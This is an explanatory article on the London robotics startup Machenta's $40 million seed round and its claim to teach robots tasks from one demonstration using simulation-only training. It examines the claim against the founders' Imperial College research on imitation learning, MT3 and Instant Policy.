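# Machenta's $40 million plan to train robots through simulation

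## What Machenta announced and what "instantly" means

Machenta, a London company that grew out of research at Imperial College London, is building an AI model that should let a robot do a new task after a single example. On 27 October 2026, Imperial announced that Machenta had raised $40 million in a seed round, the first sizeable investment a startup takes from outsiders. The venture-capital firms Creandum and Union Square Ventures led the round. Imperial calls it the largest seed round raised by a UK robotics startup, according to *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data* (Dina, 2026). Machenta would not tell Business Insider its valuation, so outsiders can't work out what share of the company the $40 million bought.

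*Imperial robotics AI spinout Machenta breaks seed funding record raising £40 million* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial's student newspaper Felix, gives the sum in pounds. Tech.eu's *London robotics startup Machenta raises $40M seed investment* (2026) and the other reports give it in dollars. A pound is worth more than a dollar, so both figures can't be right, and the pound sign is probably a mistake.

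The founders are Edward Johns, a professor of robot learning at Imperial and now Machenta's chief executive, and Vitalis Vosylius, his former PhD student. They started the company in late 2025, and it had 11 staff when it announced the round. The research behind it began six years ago in Johns's Robot Learning Lab at Imperial. In the lab's early experiments, Dina writes, after a person guided the robot through a task, it needed about 30 minutes of extra data collection before it could do the task alone. Johns and Vosylius founded Machenta to eliminate that extra step. The new money will fund a larger version of the model and a new office and lab in King's Cross.

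### The basic ideas, with a robot packing a box

Someone might want a robot arm with a gripper to move a mug from the bench in front of it into an open cardboard box to one side.

At each moment $t$ the robot has an observation $o_t$ (a camera image, the position of the gripper, whether its fingers are open) and needs an action $a_t$ (say, two centimetres forward, one down, fingers still open). The program that turns the observation into the action is the policy:

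$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

The policy typically runs several times a second. If the mug slides, the next image shows its new position, and the policy can correct the movement.

An engineer can write such a policy by hand, listing the coordinates the gripper must pass through. Johns told Koetsier in *Teaching robots like humans*, an interview about his Imperial lab's research, that this works for a single well-defined task. But the number of possible tasks is endless, and each one needs its own engineering.

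Imitation learning replaces the hand-written code with demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of the task. To make one, a person might take hold of the arm and move the mug into the box with it, or steer the arm remotely, which roboticists call teleoperation. The plainest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. Suppose that one packing demonstration lasts 20 seconds and the computer saves ten observations a second. That gives 200 pairs of observation and action, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make its predictions match:

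$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{200} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

A network trained on only those 200 pairs will probably fail once someone moves the mug. Its errors also compound, because a slightly wrong movement leads to a view that wasn't in the demonstration, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. The usual remedy is more demonstrations, with the mug in many positions. Johns says one new task ordinarily takes hundreds of demonstrations and a couple of days of training. Someone who then wants the robot to fold a towel has to repeat most of that work.

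In-context learning puts the demonstration in a different place. Instead of using it to change the weights, the user supplies it as an input, alongside the current observation:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, D)$$

Here $D$ is the recording of the mug going into the box, and $\theta$ is unchanged. If $D$ is instead a recording of a towel being folded, the same network should output folding movements. Johns compares this to prompting a language model with text. This approach only works if the network can already apply a demonstration to a new arrangement of objects, and it needs training examples from a great many tasks to learn that.

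Those examples are hard to get. Johns points out that companies building language models found the text already on the internet, whereas working robots will produce large amounts of data only once people have found a use for them, and robots without that data are not yet useful enough for people to buy. Robotics companies also keep their data private. Simulation is one way around this. Software models the bench, mug, box and camera, and can put the virtual mug in thousands of positions without anyone at a real bench.

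The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a model trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. The software may not reproduce how real mugs reflect light, cardboard flaps bend, or grippers slip. To use invented numbers, if a policy packed the virtual box on 95 attempts out of 100 and the real one on 60, the gap would be 35 percentage points. Training in simulation eases the shortage of data, but its success depends on how well the virtual scenes prepare the model for real ones.

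### Machenta's claims about its model

Four technical claims recur in the coverage.

- One demonstration is enough. Johns told Business Insider that the model needs to see a new task only once, and gave packing a box and tidying a table as examples. Dina relays the interview.
- The model needs no further training for the new task. This comes from the same interview. It would mean that the weights stay fixed, as in the second formula for the policy above, and that the user doesn't wait for anything to train.
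- The training data contain nothing from the real world. Johns's phrase to Business Insider was that the model uses no "single pixel of real-world data". Much of the industry is going the other way and paying for recordings of people at work. Carrillo suggests that simulated data may also avoid the privacy problems of filming people on a large scale.
- One model works on several kinds of robot. Imperial's announcement, again by way of Dina, has a single model learning to pack and tidy on different robots, including humanoids. Carrillo attributes the same claim to the company.

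All four claims come from Johns, the company or Imperial, which was announcing its own spin-out's success. Several outlets repeated them, but that adds no independent support. Readers also can't judge the claims from the coverage, because it gives no figures for how many rollouts (attempts at a task) the robots made, how many succeeded, or how different the robots were. For example, "works on humanoids" could describe a robot that packs boxes all day or one that has only done so for a video.

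Rob (2026), in *Machenta*, gives the one account of a test with outsiders present. A team from Creandum visited the London lab in May 2026 with its own props (three baseball caps, a roll of paper and a Chinese lucky cat). Rob reports that the robot repeated a task after one showing and carried on without retraining when the objects had moved. The visitors' choice of props strengthens the test, since nobody could have tuned the model to them beforehand. But Rob is an AI agent that writes for the Russian-language site Eclibra, and the visitors went on to co-lead the funding round. The account is some evidence that the demonstration can work on unfamiliar objects, but it includes no count of attempts or failures, so it is unclear how often it does. Rob also writes that Machenta has no product on sale.

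### Where the demonstration comes in

Some coverage has muddled the order of events. *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots ‘Instantly’* (Koetsier, 2026), a short summary of a Forbes article, first describes robots that can learn a new task without "even a single real-world demonstration". The next paragraph describes them learning after seeing the task once, "entirely in simulation", from a "digital demo". A reader could easily conclude that nobody has to show the robot anything, or that the user has to build a simulation of each new job.

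About twelve hours later, a second summary of the same article appeared under the same headline. In it, Koetsier (2026) correctly says that a large neural network is first trained in simulation and a user then prompts it with one demonstration. That agrees with what Johns told Business Insider and with how he described his lab's earlier work on in-context learning. For the box, the sequence would be as follows.

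| Stage | Who does it | Data | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training | Machenta | Simulated scenes only | Before any user has a task in mind |
| Demonstration | The user | One example of the mug going into the box | Once for each new task |
| Doing the task | The robot | The demonstration, plus live camera images | Every time the box needs packing |

"Instantly" refers to the time between the second and third stages. This was about half an hour in the early Imperial experiments, and it is days in the ordinary imitation learning that Johns describes. Machenta claims to have cut it to almost nothing. It doesn't include the general training, which may have taken weeks or months of computing, or the time the user spends on the demonstration.

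"No real-world data" is similarly limited, because it describes only the first stage. A robot packing a real box still needs real images of it, and an example that a user gives at the bench is also a real-world recording. The claim is that none of this data is used in training.

The second summary also contains an error, the claim that the robot understands the task "for good" after one demonstration. In-context learning doesn't change the network's weights, so the model itself retains nothing. The robot can pack boxes next week if somebody has saved the recording and supplies it again, which is easy enough to arrange. Because the weights don't change, teaching the robot to fold towels can't damage its ability to pack boxes, whereas retraining a network on a new task sometimes makes it worse at old ones. Practice alone doesn't improve the network either, so it is no better at packing after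 a thousand boxes than after the first.

The coverage is vague about what the user does at the second stage. Dina writes that the model needs to "see" the task done, and Carrillo writes that someone shows the robot the task. Either description could mean that a worker packs the box by hand in front of a camera, or that the worker moves the robot's arm through the job. A recording of the robot's own arm contains the gripper's positions, which the model can adapt fairly directly, while a video of human hands must first be translated into movements a gripper can make. The two methods would also differ a good deal in convenience for a factory. In the early Imperial experiments the person guided the robot, and Machenta may still do it that way.

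Johns argued to Koetsier that a robot with a fixed list of tasks soon stops being useful, because the owner will want something that isn't on the list and the manufacturer won't spend a month training the robot for one customer. He wanted visitors to the Imperial lab to be able to walk in, think of a task, teach it to the robot, and step back to watch. Machenta calls this "physical vibe coding", according to Tech.eu. In ordinary vibe coding, a person tells an AI model in plain words what a piece of software should do, and the model writes the code. Johns expects manufacturing to be the first market.

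Johns was more modest about which tasks were within reach of the lab's methods. He listed picking things up, putting them down, and opening doors and drawers, which take smooth movements with a precision of about half a centimetre. He would leave objects that move during the task for another year or so. He expected more simulated training data to bring finer and more varied movements. At half-centimetre precision, dropping a mug into an open box looks feasible, but tucking a cardboard flap into a narrow slot might not be. Johns didn't mention Machenta in the interview, and the company's model may well be past these limits already.

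### What is public about the model

Machenta calls its system a Vision-Demo-Action model, or VDA. The name plays on vision-language-action models, which typically take a camera image and an instruction in words, such as "put the mug in the box", and output movements. Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* describes these as a type of robot foundation model, a large network that developers train once on broad data and then use for many purposes. Machenta's model replaces the words with a demonstration. This helps with jobs that are easier to show than to describe, such as packing boxes the way a particular company wants. However, somebody has to be able to do the job in front of the robot, which sometimes takes longer than giving an instruction in words.

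Rob adds that the model works in a closed loop, so it keeps taking in new camera images as the robot moves and doesn't just replay the demonstrated path. This fits the story of the robot coping with objects that had moved, though his claim comes from the same weak source.

Brief searches found no technical paper on the model and no company site with specifications. Reports of the launch don't give the size of the network, the amount of simulated data, the kind of camera, the format of the demonstration or a success rate on any task. The missing success rates matter most, because Johns's own view of safety relies on empirical evaluation and none is public for Machenta's model. He told Koetsier that requiring a fundamental proof of safety would keep robots out of many settings, and that control over the demonstration and the training data should be enough when combined with an empirical evaluation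 showing that the robot is robust and safe.

The founders' published research at Imperial is the best available guide to how the company's model might work. In the interview, Johns distinguished two lines of this research. One taught a robot 1,000 tasks in a day by splitting each movement into an approach to the object and an interaction with it, and wasn't really based on prompting. The other, Instant Policy, is a network trained on simulated data that takes a demonstration as its prompt. Machenta's description of its model sounds much more like Instant Policy, and Vosylius was the first author of that paper, according to Rob. Given this resemblance, it seems likely that the company's model was developed from Instant Policy, but none of the launch reports confirms that the two share a design.

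## Learning a task by splitting it into approach and manipulation

At Imperial, Johns and Vosylius wanted to reduce the hundreds of demonstrations that behavioural cloning ordinarily needs for each task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, a 2025 paper they wrote with Dreczkowski and Vitiello, gives demonstration counts for four well-known systems.

| System | Published | Tasks | Demonstrations | Per task |
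|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 2021 | 100 | about 26,000 | about 260 |
| RT-1 | 2023 | 744 | about 130,000 | about 175 |
| MT-ACT | 2024 | 38 | 7,500 | about 200 |
| ALOHA Unleashed | 2024 | | | about 8,000 |

ALOHA Unleashed taught complex jobs to a pair of arms, which probably explains its much higher figure. All four counts come from past work, and a network with broad earlier training may need fewer demonstrations for each new task. But at 200 per task, 1,000 tasks would require 200,000 recordings. At a minute each, they would take more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work, not counting the time spent putting the objects back.

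A single network needs this many because it has to learn both how to reach an object from anywhere on the bench and what to do when it gets there. The Imperial lab proposed handling the two separately.

### A robot that films the object

The gripper can take almost any route across the bench, as long as it arrives above the mug at the right height and angle. The last few centimetres, when the fingers close on the handle, matter a great deal. In *Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning*, Johns (2021) therefore had the person demonstrate only this last part. He called the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at the start of this part the "bottleneck".

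If the gripper can return to the same pose relative to the mug, the same movements should pick the mug up again, wherever it now stands. The robot can replay the recorded velocities, measured in the gripper's frame of reference, instead of learning a policy for the manipulation. It only has to learn how to find the bottleneck from a camera image.

To learn that, it needs images labelled with the right answer, and it can make these without help. The camera is on the robot's wrist, so moving the camera has much the same effect on the image as moving the mug. The mug also stays where it was during the demonstration, so the robot can calculate how far it is from the bottleneck whenever it takes a picture:

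$$T_{EB} = T_{ER}\,T_{RB}$$

Each $T$ is a matrix that holds a position and an orientation. $T_{RB}$ describes the bottleneck relative to the robot's base, which the robot saved during the demonstration. $T_{ER}$ describes the base relative to the end-effector (the tool at the end of the arm, here the gripper), which the robot calculates from its joint angles. Their product describes the bottleneck relative to the end-effector, which the network must learn to predict.

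After the demonstration, the robot swept its camera over the object along 50 paths and trained a network on the results. It then made 50 more sweeps at the height of the bottleneck to train a second network that corrects the last inch. It had to repeat all this for each new object, because the networks started with no information about what the object looked like.

Johns tested the robot on eight tasks, with the object in 20 positions for each, and it succeeded 70% of the time on average. It never failed to put the lid on a bottle, lift the lid of a box or scoop up a small bag. It got an electrical plug into its socket 9 times out of 20, and a knife into its rack only twice. In a separate test without the last-inch correction, the gripper arrived about 5 millimetres and 6 degrees off on average, which is a large error for inserting a plug. The socket could slide along the table as the plug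 pushed against it, and Johns thinks the result would have been worse if the socket had been fixed in place.

### The half-hour of extra data collection

Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning best matches the half-hour of extra data collection that Dina relays from Business Insider. The closest published figure is 40 minutes, which is how long Valassakis, Papagiannis and colleagues (2022) gave it to collect images when they compared it with their own method in *Demonstrate Once, Imitate Immediately (DOME)*. Training took another 18.5 minutes.

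Another of the lab's methods had the same requirement. *Learning Multi-Stage Tasks with One Demonstration via Self-Replay* (Di Palo and Johns, 2021) extended the idea to tasks with several stages, such as picking up a cup and then placing it on a plate. The robot films the cup from many angles, replays the demonstrated grasp, and then films the plate. The person spends about a minute on the demonstration and resets the scene once.

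The better of the two versions succeeded on 73% to 88% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 7% to 42% for plain behavioural cloning with 20 demonstrations. Its success rate also fell less as stages were added. In a cube-stacking test, it dropped from 100% with one stage to 80% with four, while the rate for a multi-stage form of behavioural cloning with 30 demonstrations dropped from 90% to 35%.

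In this paper, Di Palo and Johns allowed a rival method 30 minutes for trial and error, and spent 30 minutes recording demonstrations for behavioural cloning. The half-hour in Business Insider is probably instead a rounded figure for Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning, or perhaps for both methods.

DOME eliminated the wait by using two networks that Valassakis and colleagues had trained beforehand, entirely in simulation, on images of random 3D objects. One finds the demonstrated object in the live camera image, even among clutter. The other compares the live image with the one from the start of the demonstration and calculates how to move the gripper until they match. If the object looks too small, for example, the gripper is too high and should descend. Because the training covered so many shapes, both networks could work with a new object immediately.

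DOME succeeded between 87% and 100% of the time on seven real tasks, each tested with the object in 30 positions. Half of those positions had other objects nearby. The older method placed a cup on a plate every time on a clear table but never on a cluttered one.

So the lab had removed the half-hour step by 2022, more than three years before Johns and Vosylius founded Machenta. According to Dina, they founded the company to get rid of that step. Both accounts can be true if the company aimed to remove it for ordinary use, because DOME worked only under narrow conditions. The robot had to handle the same object used in the demonstration, since even a small difference in shape could spoil the replay. The user also had to start with the object well centred in the camera's view, and the experiments covered only approaches from directly above.

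### How MT3 inserts a plug

Dreczkowski and colleagues published Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer, or MT3, in Science Robotics in November 2025. It is the method Johns mentioned to Koetsier for teaching 1,000 tasks in a day. MT3 keeps the split and the replay and adds a library of demonstrations, so one system can do many tasks and try to manipulate objects that differ from those it was shown.

Suppose a user wants the robot to insert a plug already in its gripper. They bring the plug to within 10 centimetres of the socket, start recording, and push it in. The system stores the recording with a short description of the task. Later, after the socket has moved, the user asks the robot to insert the plug again.

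1. **Find the socket.** A depth camera on the robot's head takes a picture, and a vision model picks out the pixels that belong to the socket. Software converts these into a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces the camera can see.
2. **Retrieve a demonstration.** The system first uses the description to narrow the library down to recordings of plugs going into sockets. A network then reduces each socket's point cloud to a list of numbers, and the system chooses the recording whose list is most similar to that of the new socket. Both the shape of the socket and the way it is facing affect the choice.
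3. **Estimate the change in pose.** By comparing the two point clouds, the system works out the shift and turn, $T_\delta$, that would carry the old socket onto the new one.
4. **Move into alignment.** The same shift and turn, applied to the gripper's old starting pose, give its new one:

$$T_{WE}^{\text{test}} = T_\delta\,T_{WE}^{\text{demo}}$$

5. **Replay the recording.** From there, the gripper repeats the demonstrated velocities.

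An example with invented numbers shows how the last three steps fit together. In the demonstration, the socket was 50 centimetres in front of the robot and the gripper started at 40 centimetres. The socket has since moved 20 centimetres to the left and turned by 30 degrees. When the gripper's starting position is moved and turned with the socket, it is 41.3 centimetres in front of the robot and 15 to the left, still 10 centimetres from the socket and facing it. Planning software moves the arm there by any convenient route. The robot then repeats the recorded movement, "forward 10 centimetres". Because forward now points in the gripper's new direction, the plug ends up at the socket.

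But if the estimate in the third step is off by 3 millimetres, the plug will arrive that far to one side of the holes, and the replay will push it against the plastic.

MT3 treats an unfamiliar object as if it were the most similar one in the library. This often works, because people pick up most mugs in roughly the same way. Teaching it another task only requires storing another recording, with no retraining.

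### Five methods compared

Splitting a task doesn't require retrieval and replay, because a neural network could handle the approach, the manipulation or both. Dreczkowski and colleagues built all four combinations of retrieval and behavioural cloning for the two phases, including MT3, which uses retrieval for both. They compared all four with MT-ACT+, a single network that learns the whole movement, in 3,450 rollouts with 70 objects.

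One experiment varied the number of demonstrations per task from 1 to 50. The robot learned 12 tasks drawn from four skills, and the researchers then tested it on those tasks and on eight more with unfamiliar objects. MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than any of the other methods with 50. The split methods as a group also beat the single network at every number of demonstrations, and their lead was largest when there were fewest demonstrations.

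In the other experiment, the total stayed at 150 demonstrations, spread over 10, 30 or 50 tasks (15, 5 or 3 per task). MT3 again performed best. Spreading the demonstrations over more tasks improved its results on unfamiliar objects, since the library was more likely to hold a close match, but worsened them on familiar ones, because retrieval has to balance a match in shape against a match in pose. It might choose a recording of the wrong box facing the right way, or of the right box facing a very different way, and either can make the attempt fail.

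The comparison was reasonably fair to the single network. The researchers generated 1,000 simulated approach paths for it from every demonstration and tuned its size to each amount of data. But in the first experiment, each method's result at each level comes from only 36 attempts with familiar objects and 24 with unfamiliar ones. If a robot succeeds on 12 of 24 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, so small differences between the methods mean little. MT-ACT+ also learned from at most 600 recordings, so the comparison can't show how MT3 would perform against a network already trained on thousands of other tasks.

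Dreczkowski and colleagues themselves expect the single network to overtake the split methods once data is plentiful. The split methods improved quickly between 1 and 10 demonstrations per task and had almost levelled off by 50, while the single network improved fastest between 10 and 50.

For MT3, the likely reason is that it copies one recording at a time. A thousand recordings of people opening boxes would give it more to choose from, but if a new box needed a movement halfway between two recorded ones, MT3 would still have to pick one. A network trained on all thousand could learn what they have in common and produce the movement in between. MT-ACT+ showed some sign of this, performing about as well with 150 demonstrations across 50 tasks as with 600 across 12.

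Using a separate network for each phase removed this benefit. The two networks performed worse on familiar objects as the 150 demonstrations covered more tasks. The researchers suspect that the approach network's training data, which consisted of simulated straight lines, had too little variety, and that the manipulation network had too few examples.

MT3 was ahead in every condition the researchers tested, so a single network overtaking it is still a forecast. They expect the crossover point to depend on how many tasks the robot has to learn and how similar those tasks are. If they are right, a developer who can get varied demonstrations very cheaply, perhaps through simulation, would have good reason to prefer a single network.

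### A thousand tasks in a day

For the larger test, Dreczkowski and colleagues gave MT3 one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, using 402 objects and a single robot arm. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, or about a minute each. The robot then made two attempts at each of these tasks and at 100 more involving unfamiliar objects, for a total of 2,200 attempts. The researchers changed the lighting, turned the objects by up to 45 degrees and left 5 to 20 other objects nearby.

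MT3 succeeded on 78.25% of attempts at the 1,000 tasks and on 68% with unfamiliar objects. These are strong results for a single demonstration, but the count of 1,000 treats the same action on different objects as separate tasks. Picking up nine different glasses, for example, counts as nine tasks. If different objects of the same kind count only once, the robot learned 534 skills, which still range widely, from unzipping a handbag to lighting a candle. The unfamiliar objects were new examples of familiar kinds, such as another kettle to place in the sink. MT3 can't do a job if its library has no suitable recording.

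Results varied a good deal with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping, stirring, placing, grasping | Above 80% | Small errors in position rarely matter |
| Inserting a plug, hanging small keys | Difficult | The alignment must be right to the millimetre |
| Swiping a card on an unfamiliar cash register | Failed | The slot is in a different place on each register |
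| Putting a book into a backpack | Often failed | The book has to lift the flap, and flaps differ in stiffness |

Two attempts are too few to give a meaningful success rate for many individual tasks. For example, swiping a card was the only task of its type, whereas placing objects accounted for 187 of the 1,000 tasks and inserting them for 112.

An expert also reviewed the failures on the 1,000 tasks to find their causes. Errors in estimating the object's pose caused 23.9% of them. For example, a kettle's spout is small compared with its body, so the system sometimes overlooked it and approached the kettle as if it faced the other way. Retrieving an unsuitable demonstration caused 22.3%, and failing to pick out the object in the image caused 19.5%. About two-thirds of the failures therefore began before the replay, and better vision models should prevent some of those.

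Most of the remaining failures involved an object the robot was already holding. If the gripper holds a plug at a slightly different angle than in the demonstration, even a perfect replay will miss the socket.

### What replay cannot correct

The replay is open-loop, meaning the robot doesn't use its camera once the recorded movement has begun. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the arm keeps pushing as before. The system might detect the failure afterwards and try again, but it can't adjust halfway through. This rules out jobs that need continual correction, such as pushing an object across a table in several steps, and makes folding unreliable, because cloth falls a little differently each time. The researchers didn't test scenes in which something blocked the recorded path, but they expect the arm would probably have hit it.

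Still, a learned policy isn't always better, even for the manipulation itself. Di Palo and Johns trained a network on ten demonstrations of this phase and compared it with replaying a single demonstration. Each method succeeded on 32 of 40 attempts across four tasks, including cutting and stacking. For short movements with rigid objects, getting the gripper to the right starting pose seems to matter more than the movement that follows. Replay is also easier to predict, because a user can check how well the two point clouds line up before the arm moves and knows which recording it will follow.

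MT3 copies every manipulation from one of its recordings of a real arm handling real kettles, mugs and backpacks, whereas Machenta describes a simulation-only approach. If Machenta's network works in a closed loop, as Rob reports, it could correct errors that MT3 can't, but it could also make errors that a replay never would. MT3's 78% is therefore a poor guide to how often Machenta's model succeeds.

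## How simulated training examples are generated

MT3 needs a person to record each task once. If a programmer had to build every virtual task, simulation would only replace that work with modeling the kettle and the stove, defining success, and finding movements that achieve it.

*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, describes a way to skip most of this. Because an in-context model gets the task from the user's demonstration, it only has to learn the general ability to follow demonstrations during training. It can learn this from movements that achieve nothing useful, as long as the examples in each set agree with one another. The paper calls such trajectories "arbitrary but consistent".

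For example, a simulated gripper might grasp a mug by its side and release it in mid-air, 10 centimetres from a bottle. This isn't a useful task for a robot, but repeating it from two examples, with the mug and bottle in new positions, trains the network in the skill its users will need. Vosylius and Johns call each of these trajectories a pseudo-demonstration, and the task shared by a set of them a pseudo-task.

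In 2017, OpenAI's *Robots that learn* had already described a simulation-trained robot that copied a task after a person performed it once in virtual reality. That robot stacked blocks, but random pseudo-tasks are meant to prepare a network for far more than one family of tasks.

### From two random objects to a training set

The generator in Instant Policy works as follows.

1. It takes two objects from ShapeNet, a large library of 3D models, and places them at random on a flat surface.
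2. It picks between two and six waypoints on or near the objects. These are poses that the gripper must reach in order, and at one or more of them the gripper opens or closes.
3. It moves a virtual gripper through the waypoints from a random starting pose. When the gripper closes, the nearest object sticks to it and travels with it until the gripper opens.
4. Three simulated depth cameras record point clouds along the way, at a uniform spacing of 1 centimetre and 3 degrees.
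5. It moves the objects and the gripper's starting pose, keeps each waypoint where it was relative to its object, and runs the sequence again.

The last step is what makes a set consistent. For waypoint $k$ in pseudo-demonstration $n$, the gripper's pose in the world is

$$T_{WE}^{(n,k)} = T_{WO}^{(n)}\,T_{OE}^{(k)}$$

Here $T_{WO}^{(n)}$ is the pose of the object, which changes every time, and $T_{OE}^{(k)}$ is the pose of the gripper relative to the object, which stays the same throughout the set. MT3 uses the same principle to transfer an old gripper pose to a socket that has moved.

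Half of the pseudo-tasks use completely random waypoints. For the other half, Vosylius and Johns wrote sampling rules that produce motions loosely resembling grasping, pick-and-place, opening and closing. They also moved the gripper slightly off course in 30% of the trajectories and added the actions that would bring it back. In 10% of the data points, they reversed the record of whether the gripper is open. Without these reversals, the network learned to keep the gripper in whatever state it was already in, and never tried to grasp an object again after missing it.

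The following three examples use the mug and bottle, with invented numbers. The gripper closes 4 centimetres to the right of the mug's centre, at a height of 5 centimetres, then opens 10 centimetres to the left of the bottle, at a height of 12 centimetres. Positions are in centimetres to the right, forward and up.

| Pseudo-demonstration | Mug | Bottle | Gripper closes at | Gripper opens at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
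| First | (10, 20) | (40, 30) | (14, 20, 5) | (30, 30, 12) |
| Second | (30, 15) | (15, 40) | (34, 15, 5) | (5, 40, 12) |
| Third | (20, 35), turned 90° | (45, 10) | (20, 39, 5) | (35, 10, 12) |

In the third scene, the mug has turned anticlockwise, which moves the gripper's closing point from the mug's right side to its far side.

The first two become the context, and the network has to predict the actions of the third. Once the gripper has closed, a straight path to the opening point is 33.4 centimetres long, so the correct first centimetre is 0.45 to the right, 0.87 back towards the robot and 0.21 up. Training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to those numbers. In simplified form:

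$$\min_\theta \sum_t \lVert \pi_\theta(o_t^{(3)}, D_1, D_2) - a_t^{(3)} \rVert^2$$

Of the $N$ pseudo-demonstrations in a set, $N-1$ go into the context. Vosylius and Johns varied this number from one to five so that the network would work with however many demonstrations a user provided.

Random tasks also train the network to use its context. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots*, that a network doesn't need a demonstration if the scene already determines the right action. If every training scene with a mug and a stove ended with the mug on the stove, the network could do well while ignoring its context. With pseudo-tasks, the same mug and bottle could belong to many different jobs, so the network has to use the context to determine which one it is doing.

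### Leaving out the physics

Many of these trajectories are physically impossible. The gripper may pass through the bottle, or pick up a mug at a point where no real gripper could hold it. Vosylius and Johns argue that this doesn't matter, because the user's demonstration will show a grasp that holds and a path that a real arm can follow. The network only has to adapt these to a new arrangement, and doesn't have to learn how to grasp the object.

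Generating the data takes very little computation because the software doesn't simulate physics. It doesn't need to plan a feasible movement or discard attempts in which the mug slips. The generator replaced old examples with new ones while the network trained. Training took about five days on a single gaming graphics card and used roughly 700,000 trajectories, or between one and two per second.

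Later work from Johns's lab suggests that the grasps can't always be arbitrary. In *SynthICL*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the generator to produce ordinary colour images instead of point clouds. They gave the objects random textures, varied the lighting and camera positions, and used a more realistic renderer. They replaced the random grasps with ones that GraspNet, a grasp-finding system, had calculated in advance for each object, but they still didn't simulate physics.

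They then trained the same model on 3 million trajectories from each version of the generator and tested it on real tasks. The two versions with random grasps succeeded on 9% and 11% of attempts, compared with 79% for the full version. The better renderer accounted for about 14 percentage points.

Vosylius and Johns had succeeded on 89% of real attempts without this refinement, so unrealistic grasps don't ruin every model. Camera placement probably explains the difference. SynthICL uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and Qian and colleagues suspect that after a badly placed grasp the object often fills that camera's view or falls outside it. The network then has little to learn from the image. The real-robot version of Instant Policy used two cameras beside the workspace, which would still capture the object. So the pseudo-demonstrations can ignore weight and friction, but their camera images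 have to resemble those from a real robot.

Qian and colleagues also had to stop the network from learning a shortcut. If the wrist image at the moment of grasping is almost identical in the context and in the new scene, the network may learn to close the gripper only when the two images match. So they shifted each waypoint by about half a centimetre and 5 degrees.

Machenta hasn't described how it generates its data. Of the two published methods, SynthICL fits Machenta's claim about real-world data better, because Vosylius and Johns gave their model some extra training on real demonstrations before testing it on a physical robot. However, Vosylius is not an author of SynthICL, and the lab published it after he and Johns started the company. SynthICL also processes its images with DINOv3, a vision network that Meta trained on real photographs. If Machenta's model uses a similar component,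 its "single pixel" claim would apply only to the robot training.

### Can random waypoints cover every task?

Vosylius and Johns suggest that, in theory, enough randomisation would put every task a user might bring inside the "convex hull" of the training trajectories. The convex hull of a set is everything that can result from averaging its members, with any weights:

$$\left\{ \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 \right\}$$

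Each $\tau_i$ is a trajectory and each $\lambda_i$ is its weight. If the data include one trajectory where a gripper approaches a mug from the left and another where it approaches from the right, the hull also contains the approaches in between.

Taken literally, this condition is very demanding. A pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so six waypoints take 36. If each number has a minimum and a maximum, the hull contains every combination only when the data include all the corners, where every number is at one extreme or the other. There are $2^{36}$ corners, or about 69 billion, nearly 100,000 times the number of trajectories in the training run. Averages can also be bad movements, since averaging a path to the left of a vase with a path to its right gives a path through the vase.

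A network probably needs much less than full coverage, because it can learn what closing on a handle looks like and reuse that in many tasks. This is a reason to expect variety to help, but not a guarantee. Randomisation also can't add anything that the generator never varies, and several common jobs depend on such things.

A pseudo-demonstration records the camera images, where the gripper is and whether it is open. It contains no forces, and an object in the gripper never slips. A network can't learn from this to press harder when a plug sticks or to ease off when a glass starts to bend a flimsy shelf. Both Instant Policy and SynthICL perform poorly on tight fits and complicated contact.

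In Vosylius and Johns's procedure, an object moves only while it is stuck to the gripper, so bumping a can with the gripper doesn't move it. That may be why pushing cans together was the weakest of their 16 real tasks, with 5 successes in 10 attempts. Qian and colleagues' generator produces certain common movements more often, including a pushing pattern.

ShapeNet objects are rigid, unlike soft materials such as towels. Instant Policy still completed a fold-in-half task in 7 of 10 attempts after one demonstration. A single fold is close to picking up one edge and placing it on the other, so this result is little evidence of how the method would handle a shirt that needs five folds, each starting from the shape the last one left.

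Six waypoints are enough to pick up and put down three objects, but a longer job, such as packing ten items into a box, would need at least 20. The network also chooses each action without remembering its earlier observations, so it can't do a job where the same view requires different actions at different times, such as pressing a doorbell exactly twice. Vosylius and Johns sometimes saw the robot stall or move back and forth between two positions, and suspect the lack of memory is part of the reason.

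The virtual gripper doesn't avoid obstacles. In simulated tests, the robot sometimes hit a lamp while moving straight towards its switch.

The paper also contains a more direct test of coverage. Vosylius and Johns evaluated the network on 24 tasks from RLBench, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They then trained it further, with half the data coming from ordinary demonstrations of 12 of those tasks, 20 per task. Average success on the other 12 tasks rose from 64% to 82%. This suggests that the random trajectories had not covered those tasks well, since 240 demonstrations of different tasks should otherwise have made little difference. However, some of the gain may have come from the network getting used to RLBench's virtual objects and cameras, because the extra demonstrations came from the same simulator.

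Vosylius and Johns turned the RLBench objects by no more than 60 degrees either way, partly to match the range of poses in their pseudo-demonstrations, so even that test didn't cover larger rotations. They could probably add these just by changing a setting in the generator. Adding obstacles or longer sequences would take more work, and realistic contact would require the physics they left out.

### More data and larger networks

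Since the generator can keep producing new examples, a developer can continue training for as long as there is money for computing. Vosylius and Johns trained networks of 69 million, 117 million and 178 million weights this way. The error on pseudo-demonstrations kept out of the training data fell with both longer training and larger networks.

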